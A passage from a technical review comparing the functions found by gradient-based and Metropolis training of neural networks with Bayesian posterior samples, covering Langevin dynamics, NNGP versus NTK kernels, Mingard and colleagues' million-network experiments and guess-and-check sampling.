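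Whitelam and colleagues checked the zero-temperature result on two networks learning a sine curve. They averaged 1,000 runs for a shallow network with 90 parameters and 100 runs for a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters. The averaged weights closely followed those of normalised gradient descent, apart from some discrepancy in the largest weights of the shallow network. The steps were very small, with σ about 0.0000025 in the shallow network.

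For small enough steps, half of all proposals lower the loss, so a zero-temperature acceptance rate well below 50% is a sign that the steps are too large for the equivalence to hold. In the previous section's measurements, the acceptance rate at a fixed step size became very small as the loss approached zero. The claim about the path is therefore least secure near interpolation.

### Training digits with Metropolis moves

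A 2022 paper by Whitelam and colleagues compared Metropolis moves with gradient descent at practical step sizes. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 16 units (13,002 parameters in all) on the 60,000 training images of handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset. They minimised the squared error with a zero-temperature Metropolis chain and with plain gradient descent, using all the data at every step, and tried a range of step sizes for each. After 100,000 passes, the best accuracy on the 10,000 test images was about 95% for Metropolis and 96% for gradient descent.

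Gradient descent learned faster at first and worked well over a wider range of step sizes. Someone who tried only one badly chosen σ could have concluded that the Metropolis method doesn't work at all. The one-point gap is also no larger than the variation among 30 Monte Carlo runs on the same problem with identical settings, which was about one point.

This result is weak evidence about the posterior. The chain never accepts an uphill move, so it is an optimiser, and its local moves tend to go down the gradient. Similar accuracy is roughly what the claim about the path predicts. Testing whether typical weights that fit the data generalise requires either a chain run until its state no longer depends on its starting point or independent random draws.

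Whitelam and colleagues also introduced an adaptive variant, aMC. After each accepted move, it shifts the centre of future proposals towards that move, which rather resembles momentum. After a set number of consecutive rejections, it cuts the step size by 5% and resets the centre to zero. An optional rule scales the step for each weight so that every unit's input changes by about the same amount. On the sine-curve task, these changes kept the acceptance rate high and nearly constant as the loss fell and the network grew.

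The adaptive method, aMC, also trained ResNet-18, a network of about 11 million parameters, to 99.2% accuracy on MNIST, though gradient descent reached the same accuracy in less time. The methods differed more where gradients were unreliable, as when a simple recurrent network had to distinguish 0s from 1s by reading an image's 784 pixels one at a time. Gradient descent and Adam failed to train this network, even after a search over learning rates, whereas aMC reached 99.8% accuracy. When the gradient is too small to guide the weights, they still diffuse under Metropolis moves and can eventually reach a region where learning resumes.

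The function aMC had learned at a given time depended on its settings. For a target made of a smooth curve plus a small, rapid oscillation, aMC had learned the oscillation completely under one setting when it had not learned it at all under another. A Metropolis search that stops early can therefore have an implicit bias of its own. Raising the temperature alone would not make aMC sample the posterior. Its proposals are no longer symmetric and depend on past moves, so the simple acceptance rule would not preserve the posterior.

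### Why Langevin dynamics ends at the posterior

The claim about the destination holds exactly for Langevin dynamics in the limit of small steps. In continuous time, the dynamics are

dw = −∇C(w) dt + √(2T) dZ

where dZ is a vector of independent Gaussian increments with variance dt. Consider a large population of such chains with density p(w). The gradient carries probability downhill, and the noise carries it from crowded regions to emptier ones. The net flow at w is

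J(w) = −p(w)∇C(w) − T∇p(w)

If p(w) ∝ exp(−C(w)/T), its gradient is −p(w)∇C(w)/T, so the second term becomes +p(w)∇C(w) and cancels the first. The flow is then zero everywhere, and the density stops changing. Zero flow is detailed balance in continuous time, and the stationary density is the posterior p_T(w|S) from the first section.

Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, work through the same argument with the Fokker-Planck equation, which describes how a density changes under drift and noise. They also show that weight decay of strength γ, a pull of −γw towards zero, produces a Gaussian prior with variance T/γ per weight. Lowering the temperature T with γ fixed therefore narrows the prior as well as sharpening the fit to the data. To keep the prior fixed, γ must be lowered in proportion to T.

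The starting weights have no effect on this stationary distribution, but in ordinary training without weight decay, only the distribution of starting weights could serve as a prior. Without weight decay, Langevin dynamics would not reach a stationary distribution on most networks, because it would diffuse forever along directions that leave the loss unchanged.

Much recent theory about "trained" networks rests on the Langevin result. Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, say that they train networks with SGLD, but the algorithm they analyse uses the full-batch gradient, and its only noise is added Gaussian noise. Bauer, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs*, call this kind of training a naive approximation of SGD. When such theories match simulations, they match posterior samples, which may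 differ from the networks SGD finds.

In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied a one-layer attention network, a component of language models, as it learned to copy the preceding symbol in a sequence. Their theory of the posterior predicts an abrupt switch to the copying solution at about 300 training examples. They confirmed the transition in both Bayesian sampling and ordinary training with Adam. This is encouraging, but two methods can switch to the same solution at the same point and still give individual functions different probabilities.

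### When SGD approximates the posterior

With a constant learning rate, minibatch noise keeps SGD moving around a minimum. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) proposed using this movement to approximate the posterior. Under their assumptions, constant-rate SGD has a stationary distribution centred on the optimum, and tuning its settings can bring that distribution close to the posterior.

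A single direction near a minimum shows how the tuning works. Let h be the curvature of the mean loss and c the variance of the gradient from one example to another. With learning rate η and batch size B, the stationary variance of SGD is about ηc/(2Bh). If we ignore the prior, the posterior variance at T = 1 is 1/(Nh). The two agree when

η = 2B/(Nc)

For N = 10,000, B = 100 and c = 1, this gives a learning rate of 0.02.

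However, c usually differs between directions. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that minibatch noise is highly anisotropic and tends to align with the curvature of the loss. If c = h in every direction, as for a correctly specified model near its true weights, SGD has variance η/(2B) in all directions, while the posterior variance is 1/(Nh). If one direction has 100 times the curvature of another, the posterior is ten times as wide in the flatter direction, but SGD is equally wide in both. No single learning rate and batch size can give ordinary SGD the posterior's shape, although a separate learning rate for each direction could.

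Smith and Le describe SGD by a noise scale of approximately ηN/B and a matrix F(w), the covariance of the gradients between examples. If F were the same everywhere and proportional to the identity matrix, SGD would be Langevin dynamics at a temperature proportional to the noise scale. They note that Mandt and colleagues' analysis holds only near a minimum, where F is roughly constant. Smith and Le's equation allows F to vary and so covers all of training, but SGD is then no longer guaranteed to sample the posterior.

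They tested the noise scale by training a network with 800 hidden units on 1,000 digits. The batch size that gave the best test accuracy rose in proportion to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude, as it should if the ratio η/B determines the amount of noise. Accuracy fell once the learning rate exceeded about 3, where they judged that the error from finite steps became dominant. But their derivation of the scaling rule holds for any F, so the experiment doesn't test whether SGD's noise has the shape that posterior sampling requires.

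Smith and Le also give a reason to expect SGD and the posterior to agree partly but not exactly. The posterior probability of a minimum depends on its volume as well as its depth. If two minima are equally deep but one is ten times as wide in each of ten directions, a posterior sample is 10^10 times as likely to come from the wide one. Minibatch noise also drives SGD away from sharp minima, so SGD and the posterior could favour many of the same solutions, though no formula guarantees that they do so in the same ratio.

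### Where the approximation breaks down

Minibatch noise shrinks where the network fits its training examples well. With squared error, the noise and the gradient both vanish once the network fits every example exactly, so SGD without weight decay stops. Langevin dynamics at any positive temperature would keep moving through the low-loss region. With cross-entropy, the gradients shrink but don't reach zero, so SGD slows down instead of stopping.

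*Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) studies a sampler whose stationary distribution is the posterior when it uses exact gradients. The paper proves that if minibatch noise is stronger in some directions than in others, any stationary distribution the sampler reaches differs from the posterior. SGD may also reach a steady state that lacks detailed balance. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) describes how probability in such a state can keep circulating around a critical point although the overall density no longer changes.

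Researchers also question whether the noise is Gaussian. Smith and Le looked at the gradient of one randomly chosen weight just after initialisation. Its distribution had two peaks across single examples but was close to Gaussian for batches of 30. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* cites other studies that found heavy tails, meaning that very large fluctuations occur far more often than they would under a Gaussian distribution. Smith and Le's measurement of one weight at the start of training is too limited to rule out heavy tails.

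Finite steps inflate the variance of SGD, as they do for an unadjusted sampler. For a quadratic loss of curvature h and a learning rate η, *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization* (2026) gives the inflation factor as 1/(1 − ηh/2), even when the noise is the same in every direction. Careful sampling uses a small ηh, but optimisers often take much larger steps. Relative to the Langevin value, the variance is twice as large at ηh = 1 and ten times as large at ηh = 1.8.

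Training also usually ends before SGD reaches a stationary distribution. In a direction of curvature h, the influence of the starting point takes about 1/(ηh) steps to decay, where η is the learning rate. If the loss is flat in some direction and weight decay adds a curvature of 0.0001, this takes about 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. With 10,000 examples and batches of 100, that is 1,000 passes through the data. A run that stops at zero training error normally ends much sooner, so its weights in flat directions still depend on their initial values.

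### Why low temperature is not gradient descent

Gradient descent is Langevin dynamics without noise, but a trained network can't be treated as a posterior sample at a very low temperature, because the order of the limits changes the result. The posterior describes a chain after infinite time at a fixed temperature, whereas gradient descent sets the temperature to zero from the start.

Consider a loss with two valleys of equal width, one 0.1 lower than the other, where a chain must climb a barrier of height 1 to leave the higher valley. The typical crossing time grows roughly as e^(1/T), which is 22,000 at T = 0.1 and 485 million at T = 0.05. At T = 0.01, the lower valley has 22,000 times the posterior probability of the higher one, but a chain that starts in the higher valley takes a time of order 10^43 to reach it. The chain always ends up in the lower valley if we wait forever before lowering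 the temperature, but stays in the valley where it started if we lower the temperature first.

Metropolis chains have the same problem. Whitelam and colleagues (2020) point out that a chain at any positive temperature eventually samples the posterior, which concentrates on the global minimum as the temperature falls. But at zero temperature, the chain can't move uphill and may never reach that minimum. Their zero-temperature results on MNIST therefore don't describe the low-temperature posterior.

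The limits can differ even without a barrier. In the two-weight classifier from the first section, gradient descent never moves b. With Langevin noise, and weight decay chosen so that the prior on b keeps a variance of 1, the correlation between b and its starting value after time t is e^(−Tt). At T = 0.001, this is 0.90 after 100 units of time and 0.00005 after 10,000. The correlation goes to 1 as the temperature falls to 0 with time fixed, but it goes to 0 as time passes at any fixed positive temperature.

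An experimenter who looks at many runs might never notice this difference. If b is initialised at random from the prior, it has the same distribution across runs whether it stays still or keeps moving. The disagreement in this example comes from a, the weight that the data do constrain.

### Infinitely wide networks

In the limit of infinite width, we can solve both problems exactly for regression with squared error. The prior over functions is then the NNGP described in the first section. Its kernel K(x,x′) is the covariance between the outputs for two inputs. One computes it layer by layer, and *A Unified Kernel for Neural Network Learning* (2024) gives the recursion in a form that uses one variance v for both weights and biases:

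K_l(x,x′) = v E[φ(u)φ(u′)] + v

Here φ is the activation function, and u and u′ are Gaussian variables whose covariance is the kernel of the previous layer. Conditioning the NNGP on the training labels gives the Bayesian posterior.

Gradient descent depends on a different kernel. When it changes the weights to reduce the error on a training input x, the output at another input x′ changes in proportion to

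Θ(x,x′) = ∇_w f(x)·∇_w f(x′)

This is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). In a finite network it changes during training, but in the infinite-width limit, with suitable scaling and small steps, it keeps its initial value. Write X for the training inputs, y for their labels and f₀ for the function that the network computes at initialisation. Training to zero squared error then gives

f_trained(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x,X) Θ(X,X)⁻¹ [y − f₀(X)]

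We can also obtain an exact sample from the NNGP posterior by drawing f₀ from the prior and correcting it in the same way:

f_posterior(x) = f₀(x) + K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ [y − f₀(X)]

The two formulas differ only in the kernel. The NTK sums contributions from the weights of every trained layer, and the last layer contributes K, up to a constant. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes the NTK as the NNGP kernel plus a term from the derivatives. If we train only the last layer, the other contributions vanish and the constant cancels in the formula. Gradient descent from random starts then draws exact posterior samples, with no added noise and no Markov chain. The two distributions generally differ when we train all the layers.

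A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no biases shows how large the difference can be. In this example, the single training point has target +1, the test point lies at 60° to it, both points have length 1, and the prior variance of the output is 1. The mean prediction at the test point is K(x,x′)/K(x,x) = 0.609 with the kernel K and Θ(x,x′)/Θ(x,x) = 0.471 with Θ.

| What produces the function | Mean output at 60° | Variance | Probability of a positive output |
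|---|---|---|---|
| NNGP posterior | 0.609 | 0.629 | 0.779 |
| Gradient descent on the last layer only | 0.609 | 0.629 | 0.779 |
| Gradient descent on both layers | 0.471 | 0.648 | 0.721 |

The two methods agree on the more likely label but not on its probability. For exact labels, the correction K(x,X)K(X,X)⁻¹ leaves the least variance at a test point, so networks trained in all layers always vary at least as much there as posterior samples do. The larger variance in the last row is an example.

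The two kernels also correspond to the two orders of limits. Helias and colleagues obtain the NNGP from the stationary distribution of noisy training, while the NTK comes from gradient flow without noise. A very wide network trained by Langevin dynamics at low temperature should therefore come close to the NTK solution first and reach the NNGP posterior only after noise has replaced the starting weights with fresh draws.

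Even at infinite width, the NTK formula fails if the learning rate is too large. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) puts the limit at about 2/λ₀, where λ₀ is the largest eigenvalue of the NTK at initialisation. At learning rates somewhat above this limit, training can still converge, but it changes the kernel by an amount that does not vanish as the width grows, and it ends in a flatter region of the loss.

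The NNGP only approximates the posterior of a finite network. Göring and colleagues used Langevin dynamics to train networks with 512 hidden units on a task where the label depends on the parity of a few input bits. Once the training set passed a critical size, the networks abruptly aligned with the relevant bits and their test error fell quickly. The NNGP learned the same target only gradually. Langevin dynamics samples the finite network's posterior, so in this case that posterior differed from the NNGP. When a network trained by SGD differs from the NNGP, the cause may therefore be the infinite-width approximation rather than the optimiser.

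## Counting individual functions: trained networks against the Gaussian process posterior

Mingard and colleagues compared how often training found each function with that function's posterior probability. Of the designs for comparing training with posterior sampling, only this one tests the strongest grade of agreement, in which both give the same functions with the same probabilities. They took the posterior from the NNGP, which allows independent draws, so they didn't have to worry about whether a Markov chain had mixed. But this meant using the posterior of an infinitely wide network to approximate that of the network they trained.

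### From random weights to a prediction about training

The idea came from the small Boolean network described in the first section. Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked its functions by how often random weights produced them. The function of rank r had a probability close to

P(r) = 1 / (r ln 2^128)

This is a form of Zipf's law, and it fits their sample without adjustable constants. It gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1% and the rarest about 3 × 10^−41. The common functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, which roughly measures how far a compression algorithm can shorten the list of a function's 128 outputs. They found the same pattern when they drew random weights for a convolutional network and recorded its labels for 1,000 photographs. The more probable labellings were again simpler, meaning that fewer photographs lay close to a boundary between classes.

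A biased prior is not yet evidence about training. Valle Pérez and colleagues connected the two with a PAC-Bayes theorem, which limits the average error ε of a posterior sample. For m training examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set:

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

The more probable it is that random weights fit the training set, the lower the limit on the error. If that probability, P(S), is 10^−300 for 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the average error is at most 6.8%. The limits calculated for standard image datasets followed the errors of trained networks fairly closely. But applying the theorem to trained networks requires assuming that training samples functions as the posterior does. Two procedures could also have errors within the same limit while finding different functions.

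### A million trained networks

In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a network to classify MNIST digits as even or odd. The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units each and about 1.9 million parameters. They trained it a million times on 10,000 images, using SGD with squared error and the stopping rule described in the first section. They then compared functions on 100 test images. To sample the posterior, they conditioned the NNGP on the same training labels and drew a million sets of real-valued outputs for the test images. They counted positive outputs as odd and all others as even.

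Trained networks made 1.88 errors on average and posterior samples made 1.61. The two groups shared 913 functions, which made up 97.70% of the training runs and 99.96% of the posterior draws. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both procedures. Since there are about 10^30 ways to label the test set, the average function has a posterior probability of about 10^−30.

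A given function's probability under training and its probability under the Gaussian process posterior typically agreed to within a factor of ten. This is very close on a scale of 30 orders of magnitude, but loose for someone who wants to replace trained networks with posterior samples, because a function could make up 10% of one collection and 2% of the other. The overlap of 97.70% doesn't show that the proportions match either, since two procedures can find the same functions at quite different rates.

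The differences are small but too large to be sampling noise. With a million networks in each collection, chance would move the mean number of errors by only about 0.001, and the gap is 0.27. About 23,000 training runs ended at functions that never appeared among the posterior draws, while only about 400 draws gave functions that SGD never found. SGD therefore found nearly all the functions that are common under the posterior, and also some that are very rare under it.

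### Where the overlap is smaller

Mingard and colleagues repeated the comparison on IMDb film reviews, the ionosphere dataset, and MNIST with 20% of the training labels randomised. For IMDb, they used an LSTM, which reads text one word at a time, to classify reviews as positive or negative. The ionosphere task uses 301 radar measurements. All the comparisons below use squared error, so the posterior samples are exact draws from the NNGP.

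| Task and optimiser | Mean test error, trained | Mean test error, posterior | Trained probability on shared functions | Posterior probability on shared functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SGD | 1.88% | 1.61% | 97.70% | 99.96% |
| Ionosphere, Adam | 4.59% | 5.41% | 99.8% | 43.1% |
| IMDb reviews, Adadelta | 5.22% | 5.04% | 77.0% | 54.1% |
| MNIST with 20% random labels, SGD | 13.4% | 5.80% | 24.3% | 99.3% |

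Part of the missing overlap comes from the small number of samples. The film review experiment used only 2,200 trained networks, so most functions with a probability well below 1 in 2,200 would not appear. Two samples from the same distribution would also differ in which rare functions they contained. A useful control would be to split the posterior draws in half and measure the overlap between the halves.

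Sampling can't explain the last row, where trained networks made more than twice as many errors as posterior samples. Training still found almost every function with a high posterior probability, but about three quarters of the runs ended at other functions. On the ionosphere data, by contrast, the trained networks covered less than half of the posterior. So the distribution of functions found by SGD and its variants is not consistently broader or narrower than the posterior.

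A convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and the NNGP both produced the same function more than 99% of the time. Their mean errors were nearly identical, at 2.01% for the network and 2.00% for the NNGP, but because the functions varied so little, this is a limited test of whether the two distributions agree.

Mingard and colleagues also tested the neural tangent kernel, which describes gradient descent in infinitely wide networks. Its mean error on MNIST was 1.69%, between the similar errors of the NNGP posterior and SGD. However, the functions it found carried only 65.8% of SGD's probability and 77.5% of the posterior's, a difference that comparing accuracies would not have revealed. SGD and the posterior both found every function that the tangent kernel found, but the kernel concentrated heavily on one function with two errors and missed others that were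 fairly common.

This result is odd because a theory of gradient descent predicted the outcome of gradient descent less well than a theory of random weights did. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the kernel's infinitely small learning rate may be responsible. The result is also hard to reconcile with the formulas in the previous section. When the training labels are exact, those formulas give fully trained networks at least as much variance as posterior samples at every test point, so the trained networks' predicted labels could vary less only if their mean outputs were further from zero.

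### Expectation propagation

Most classifiers train on cross-entropy, and here Mingard and colleagues had to approximate the posterior. They used the 0-1 likelihood, under which the probability of a set of labels is the probability that a Gaussian vector has a particular pattern of signs. For two inputs whose outputs have correlation ρ, the probability that both are positive is

1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/2π

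In the two-weight classifier from the first section, the outputs at 0° and 60° have a correlation of 0.5, so both are positive with probability 1/3. The training label at 0° has probability 1/2, so the posterior probability of a + at 60° is (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3, the same as measuring the arcs gave. For 10,000 training images and 100 test images, the same calculation involves 10,100 dimensions, and there is no usable formula for it.

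Expectation propagation (EP) replaces each hard requirement on a sign with an adjustable Gaussian factor. For each input in turn, the algorithm briefly restores the hard requirement, calculates the mean and variance that the output would then have, and adjusts the Gaussian factor to reproduce them. When the factors stop changing, their product is a Gaussian expression that we can integrate exactly. One run on the training labels estimates P(S). A second run, on the training labels plus a chosen labelling of the test set, estimates P(f), and P(f)/P(S) is the posterior probability.

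Both numbers are tiny, so small relative errors in their logarithms matter. If P(f) is 10^−300, a 1% error in its logarithm changes the result by a factor of 1,000, unless a similar error in P(S) cancels it. Mingard and colleagues found that EP ranks functions reasonably well but tends to make their probabilities too low. They corrected for this by multiplying all the EP probabilities for each task by a constant that made them sum to about 1. The constant was 3.59 for MNIST, 97 for the ionosphere data and 115,000 for the film reviews. The correlation between EP and training is still evidence after this correction, but agreement in their overall level is not, because the constant sets that level.

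EP can estimate probabilities far too small to measure by counting. Mingard and colleagues took the correct labels of the MNIST test set, flipped a chosen number of them at random, and used EP to estimate the posterior probability of the resulting labels. The average log probability fell almost linearly as the number of errors grew. The estimates are inexact, since they imply a total probability of about 0.1 over all functions instead of 1, but this error is small compared with how steeply the probability falls. No one can check the same curve for SGD. Mingard and colleagues conjecture that SGD's probabilities keep falling in the same way beyond the few functions that training finds.

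They checked EP itself on the Boolean network. They chose 32 of its 128 inputs as a training set, drew 10^10 sets of random weights and kept the ones that fit. This samples the exact posterior of a network with 40 units per hidden layer, without a Gaussian process. SGD's probabilities correlated with the exact ones and were of similar size, although training on cross-entropy gave the most likely functions about twice their posterior probability. EP's estimates were accurate for some of the simplest target functions and far too low for more complex ones. EP therefore plausibly causes much of the apparent disagreement under cross-entropy in the larger experiments.

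The Boolean test has a selection effect, however. Few random draws fit the training set unless random weights often produce the target function, so Mingard and colleagues chose such targets, which means the prior suited every problem in the test.

### What the optimiser changes

The NNGP posterior doesn't depend on the optimiser, so two optimisers that give different distributions over functions can't both match it. Mingard and colleagues trained the MNIST network on cross-entropy with four variants of SGD, all with a batch size of 128, and measured the mean test error at the first pass with no training errors and again 64 passes later.

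| Optimiser | At first zero training error | After 64 more passes |
|---|---|---|
| Adagrad | 2.63% | 2.19% |
| Adam | 2.20% | 1.73% |
| Adadelta | 1.23% | 1.17% |
| RMSprop | 1.02% | 1.01% |

The distributions from Adam, Adagrad, Adadelta and RMSprop all correlated strongly with the posterior. Adam and Adagrad gave similar probabilities to individual functions, as did Adadelta and RMSprop, but the two pairs differed visibly. Switching from Adagrad to RMSprop removed about 60% of the errors, a much bigger change than the gap between SGD and the posterior in the main experiment.

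Batch size mattered about as much as the choice of optimiser. With Adam, the mean error was 1.13% for batches of 32, 2.20% for 128 and 2.67% for 512. Quadrupling the learning rate at a batch size of 512 reduced the error to 2.14%, and the probabilities of the most common functions then closely matched those at a batch size of 128. This match is expected from Smith and Le's noise scale, because the ratio of learning rate to batch size is the same in both cases. Under squared error, however, larger batches generalised better, so the amount of noise can't be the whole explanation.

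Mingard and colleagues call these effects second-order, but they matter most when asking whether a posterior sample would make the same mistakes as a particular trained network. The ranking of optimisers may not hold generally, because it comes from one dataset and mostly default settings, and Mingard and colleagues warn against concluding that RMSprop is better overall.

### Simplicity bias as the proposed cause

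Mingard and colleagues argue that a very uneven posterior is enough to make gradient training find functions in proportion to their share of random weights. Suppose the weights that compute one function fill a million times as much space as those that compute another. Training then probably reaches the first function from a much larger set of starting points, even if the optimiser is ten times more likely to take some routes than others. If the two volumes differed only by a factor of two, that bias could easily decide the result.

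This argument doesn't require SGD to reach a stationary distribution. That matters because the runs stop as soon as the training error is zero. Mingard and colleagues compare it to the "arrival of the frequent" in evolution. An evolving population of RNA molecules tends to first find the shapes that random sequences produce most often, whether or not it would eventually settle on them.

Randomising some of the training labels tested this argument. It made the posterior less steeply biased towards functions with few errors, and its agreement with training became much worse (last row of the earlier table). This fits the argument, but random labels also make training harder and longer, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

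The bias comes from the prior. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) explains how this bias can be strong enough to produce generalisation. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so almost all functions are complex. If the prior probability of each function falls as 2^−K, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity has about the same total probability.

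A rough calculation shows why this is enough. Suppose a target function on 128 inputs has a complexity of 30 bits, and we train on 64 of the inputs. Under the biased prior, the target has a probability of about 2^−30, or 10^−9. A function unrelated to the target fits all 64 labels by chance with probability 2^−64, so all such functions together contribute only about 5 × 10^−20, and the target easily outweighs them after conditioning on the data. Under a uniform prior, the target has a probability of 2^−128, and its share of the posterior is one part in 2^64. A learner with no bias towards simple functions therefore does no better than chance on the remaining inputs, as Mingard, Rees and colleagues confirmed.

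Earlier work could not show that the simplicity bias causes good generalisation, because nobody could change the bias much in a ReLU network. Mingard, Rees and colleagues used a tanh network, where larger random weights weaken the bias by making the network chaotic. Their network had ten layers of 40 units, and they compared weight standard deviations of 1 and 8. At 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but that was no longer enough to offset the number of complex functions.

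They then trained both networks to zero error on 64 Boolean inputs, from 1,000 random starts for each target. On simple targets, the network with the weaker bias generalised much worse and tended to find functions more complex than the target. The other network most often found functions simpler than the target. Both networks did badly on very complex targets.

To test whether Bayes' rule predicts these results, they multiplied the prior probability of each level of complexity by the chance that functions at that level fit the data. A function with error rate ε fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m, and they averaged this probability over the five functions with the lowest error at each level. The prediction reproduced the main trends in the complexity of the functions that SGD found, for both networks and several training set sizes.

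This is better evidence of causation than a correlation in one fixed network, because the prior changed while the training algorithm stayed the same. But the standard deviation also sets the initial weights, and gradients behave differently in a chaotic network, so some of the damage could come from the optimisation. The Bayesian prediction makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the prediction is about the distribution of complexity, and many functions have the same complexity.

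### How much a high correlation proves

The comparison between individual functions contains less independent evidence than the number of functions suggests. Let p_i be the probability that a network mislabels test image i. If mistakes on different images are independent, then

P(f|S) ≈ ∏(wrong) p_i × ∏(right) (1 − p_i)

The first product covers the images that f gets wrong and the second covers the rest. Mingard and colleagues found that this formula predicts the probabilities of functions well for both SGD and the NNGP. The p_i ranged over several orders of magnitude, and SGD and the NNGP agreed fairly closely on the hardest images. Mingard and colleagues give this agreement as a reason for the strong correlation between functions.

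The 913 shared functions are therefore not 913 separate confirmations, because at most 100 numbers determine all their probabilities, and a few hard images matter far more than the others. If six images were uncertain and networks almost never mislabelled the other 94, only 64 labellings would be common. Accuracy alone accounts for most of the concentration of probability. If posterior samples made 1.61 errors on average and every image were equally hard, 92% of the probability would fall on the roughly 170,000 labellings with three errors or fewer, out of about 10^30 possible.

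The correlation could be high even if the two procedures differed in how likely they were to mislabel every image. Suppose one procedure mislabels each image with probability 0.01, and the other does so with probability 0.005 for half of the images and 0.02 for the other half. Each additional error makes a function about 100 times less likely under the first procedure, and between 50 and 200 times less likely under the second. If we take equal numbers of functions with zero, one, two and three errors, the logarithms of the two probabilities have a correlation of about 0.99. Nearly all of this correlation arises because both procedures seldom make mistakes.

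Such agreement is not guaranteed. The tangent kernel had almost the same mean error as the posterior but missed functions that accounted for about a third of SGD's probability. Training on partly random labels produced a large mismatch. There is also some evidence that the two distributions shift together when the architecture changes. When Mingard and colleagues added max-pooling, which keeps only the largest signal in each small patch of an image, to a convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST, the most probable function with one error became more common both among trained networks and under the NNGP.

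A stronger test would compare trained networks with the posterior of a different architecture. Some of the correlation would probably remain, because images that are hard for one classifier are often hard for others. Mingard and colleagues came close to this test once, when they compared a convolutional network that used batch normalisation, which rescales signals during training, with an NNGP that left it out. They judged the effect of batch normalisation to be fairly small. Without testing a larger mismatch, it is hard to tell how much of the agreement is specific to a network's prior and how much is due to the difficulty of the images.

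### Width, test-set size and difficulty

Mingard and colleagues chose wide hidden layers so that the NNGP would be a good approximation. This makes the comparison fair, but it also selects networks that are likely to behave like fixed-feature models. The previous section described a task on which the posterior of a finite network learned features that the NNGP lacked, and we can't tell from the MNIST result whether SGD would follow the finite posterior on such a task. The Boolean experiment with directly sampled weights partly addresses this, since its hidden layers had only 40 units. Mingard and colleagues suggest checking larger networks with Monte Carlo sampling.

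They propose getting around the limit of 100 test images by multiplying the results from small sets to estimate probabilities on larger ones. A second set of 100 images gave similar results to the first. But multiplying works only if mistakes on different sets are independent. On a larger set with many similar images, a network that mislabels one unusual 7 may mislabel all the others like it, making the product badly wrong.

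Harder tasks are a more serious limit. If a network labels each image correctly with probability 0.98, the correct labelling of 100 images has a probability of about 13% and will recur in any reasonable sample. At 0.70, that probability falls to 3 × 10^−16, and a million runs would almost certainly give a million different functions. Mingard and colleagues therefore had to use problems on which functions recur. They divided the image datasets into two classes, and they preprocessed the film reviews partly to make some functions common enough to count.

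The size of the training set has the same effect. With Adam and cross-entropy on MNIST, raising the number of training images from 1,000 to 20,000 cut the mean error from 6.65% to 0.89%, and the correlation with the posterior became much tighter. With only 1,000 images, squared error and the Adagrad optimiser, the functions found by posterior sampling accounted for only about 40% of the trained networks' probability. More data could make SGD a better sampler, but it also reduces the number of different errors that both procedures are likely to make. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that the optimiser's own bias may be larger on problems with higher error, where this method of counting stops working.

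## Drawing random weights until the training data are fitted

Most of the comparisons in the previous section used the posterior of an infinitely wide network. When the training set is very small, we can sample the posterior of a finite network directly by drawing random weights until a draw fits every training example (guess and check).

### Exact samples at an exponential price

Each attempt has two steps:

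1. Draw all the weights from the prior p(w).
2. Run the network on the training set. Keep the weights if every label is right, and discard them otherwise.

Drawing random weights until they fit the training data is a form of rejection sampling. The probability that a draw falls in a given region of weight space and is accepted equals the prior probability of the part of that region that fits the data. Dividing by P(S), the overall probability of acceptance, gives the region's probability under the 0-1 posterior. The accepted draws are independent samples from this posterior, so there is no step size to tune and no need to check for mixing. The fraction of draws accepted also estimates P(S), which expectation propagation could only approximate.

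The drawback is the number of attempts. As Pakman and colleagues note, the number needed for a success follows a geometric distribution, so its mean is one over the probability of success. Labelling n two-class examples by tossing a coin gets them all right with probability 2^−n, or about 1 in 1,000 for 10 examples and 1 in 4.3 billion for 32. At a million networks per second, the average wait would be 72 minutes for 32 examples and 585,000 years for 64. With ten classes, 32 examples would take an average of 10^32 attempts. A network whose prior suits the task does better than a coin, but the wait still quickly becomes impractical.

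### The volume hypothesis and its first test

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) used guess and check in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* to ask whether SGD is special. They proposed the volume hypothesis, which attributes generalisation to differences in the volume of low-loss regions, with "good hypothesis classes occupying larger volumes" (quoted in Scherlis and Belrose, 2025, *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*).

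The experiments used a version of LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 weights. It could fit the training set perfectly while mislabelling 10,000 test examples, so bad solutions exist. SGD might avoid them, or they might be too rare for any ordinary search to find.

To separate these explanations, Chiang and colleagues drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The training sets had 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They grouped the networks from each method by training loss and compared test accuracies within each group. Scaling up the weights of a network that already labels every training image correctly can make its loss arbitrarily small, so they normalised each layer's weights before computing the loss.

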